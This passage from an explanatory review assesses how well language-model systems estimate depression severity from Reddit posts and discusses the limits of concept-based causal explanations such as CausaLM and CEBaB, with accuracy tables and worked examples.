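| 20 (2019) | 36.1% | 33.1% | 20.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| 70 (2020) | 34.2% | 33.8% | 34.3% | 37.1% | 33% |
| 79 (2021) | 36.3% | 34.3% | 20.3% | 55.7% | 42–43% |

SREE gets the most answers exactly right each year, but only about a third of them, while guessing among four answers would get a quarter right. Its lead in 2020 was roughly four answers out of 946. In two of the three years, SREE does worse on the overall category than always choosing the most common one. That baseline has an advantage because it is given the most common category, but the comparison still shows that the system is far from being able to assess a person.

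Much of the drop comes from items for which SREE found no passage, which made up 36% of the items in 2021. Scoring these items 0 assumes that the person doesn't have the symptom. Manduru and Domeniconi prefer to leave them blank so that a clinician could ask about them, since people may have a symptom and never post about it.

The amount a person writes about a symptom also seems to be a poor guide to its severity. The number of passages that SREE found for an item had almost no correlation with the person's own answer (0.02 to 0.03). Yet when the language model received all the passages, its predicted severity rose with their number (a correlation of about 0.5). Reducing them to a small, varied set raised the share of exact answers by 2 to 7 percentage points.

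A passage is better evidence about the person than an attention weight, because a clinician can read it and disagree. But it may not faithfully explain the prediction, because the language model also receives the complete posts and may rely on other parts of them. A simple test would be to delete the passage and run the prediction again.

### Where the labels come from

Neither study uses diagnoses as labels. *AttentionDep* predicts the severity label of a single post. Ibrahimov and colleagues combined two public collections labelled according to clinical criteria and, because fewer than 300 posts were labelled mild, used data augmentation to raise that number to 580. A model that reproduces these labels has learned how depressed a post sounds. Manduru and Domeniconi use labels that describe the person more directly, since the users filled in the questionnaire themselves, but stress that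 these aren't diagnoses either.

Both studies use only Reddit data. Manduru and Domeniconi tested their system on users from different years, and chose some of its settings on one group and evaluated them on another. This is a fair test of how the system performs on new people on the same website. They warn that the results may not hold for other platforms, other languages or patients in a clinic.

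Feder and colleagues describe how such a transfer could fail. Suppose a doctor who writes long, detailed notes happens to see more patients with severe depression than other doctors. A model trained on these notes may treat wordiness as a sign of depression. It will do well on that doctor's new patients but may fail on the patients of a colleague who writes short notes. The same could happen with a forum whose members share a vocabulary. To detect this, researchers would have to test the model on text from other doctors or forums.

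### What naming the concepts leaves unsolved

If a hotel learns that complaints about noise lower the predicted chance that a guest will return by 10 percentage points, its staff can discuss whether that sounds right, count the complaints and think of a remedy. They couldn't do this with scores for the words "thin", "heard" and "night". Concepts can also capture a tone that no single word conveys.

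But the estimate can be wrong if the researchers failed to hold a relevant concept constant. CausaLM preserves only the control concepts they name, and its built-in checks can't reveal a missing one. Some concepts can't be separated at all. In another of Feder and colleagues' examples, a patient's depression alone determines the treatment a doctor recommends. No realistic note could then have a different depression status but the same recommendation, so the question of what the model would predict for such a note has no useful answer.

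Missing concepts can also distort the estimates for those on the list. CEBaB covers food, service, ambiance and noise, but diners also care about prices. If reviews that complain about prices also tend to complain about service, a method that uses only the four aspects will attribute part of the effect of price to service. The edited reviews avoid this problem as long as the editors don't change the remarks about price. A sparse autoencoder might add price to the list, but it can't add concepts that the text vectors don't encode.

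A list of concepts drawn from the text leaves out any cause the text never mentions. A guest may stop coming because their employer has moved to another city, and someone may sleep badly because of a new baby they never post about. Even with a perfect estimate of how noise complaints affect the model's predictions, the hotel would not know whether thicker walls would bring guests back. To find out, it could soundproof some rooms chosen at random, assign guests to rooms without regard to who they are, and compare the return rates of the two groups.
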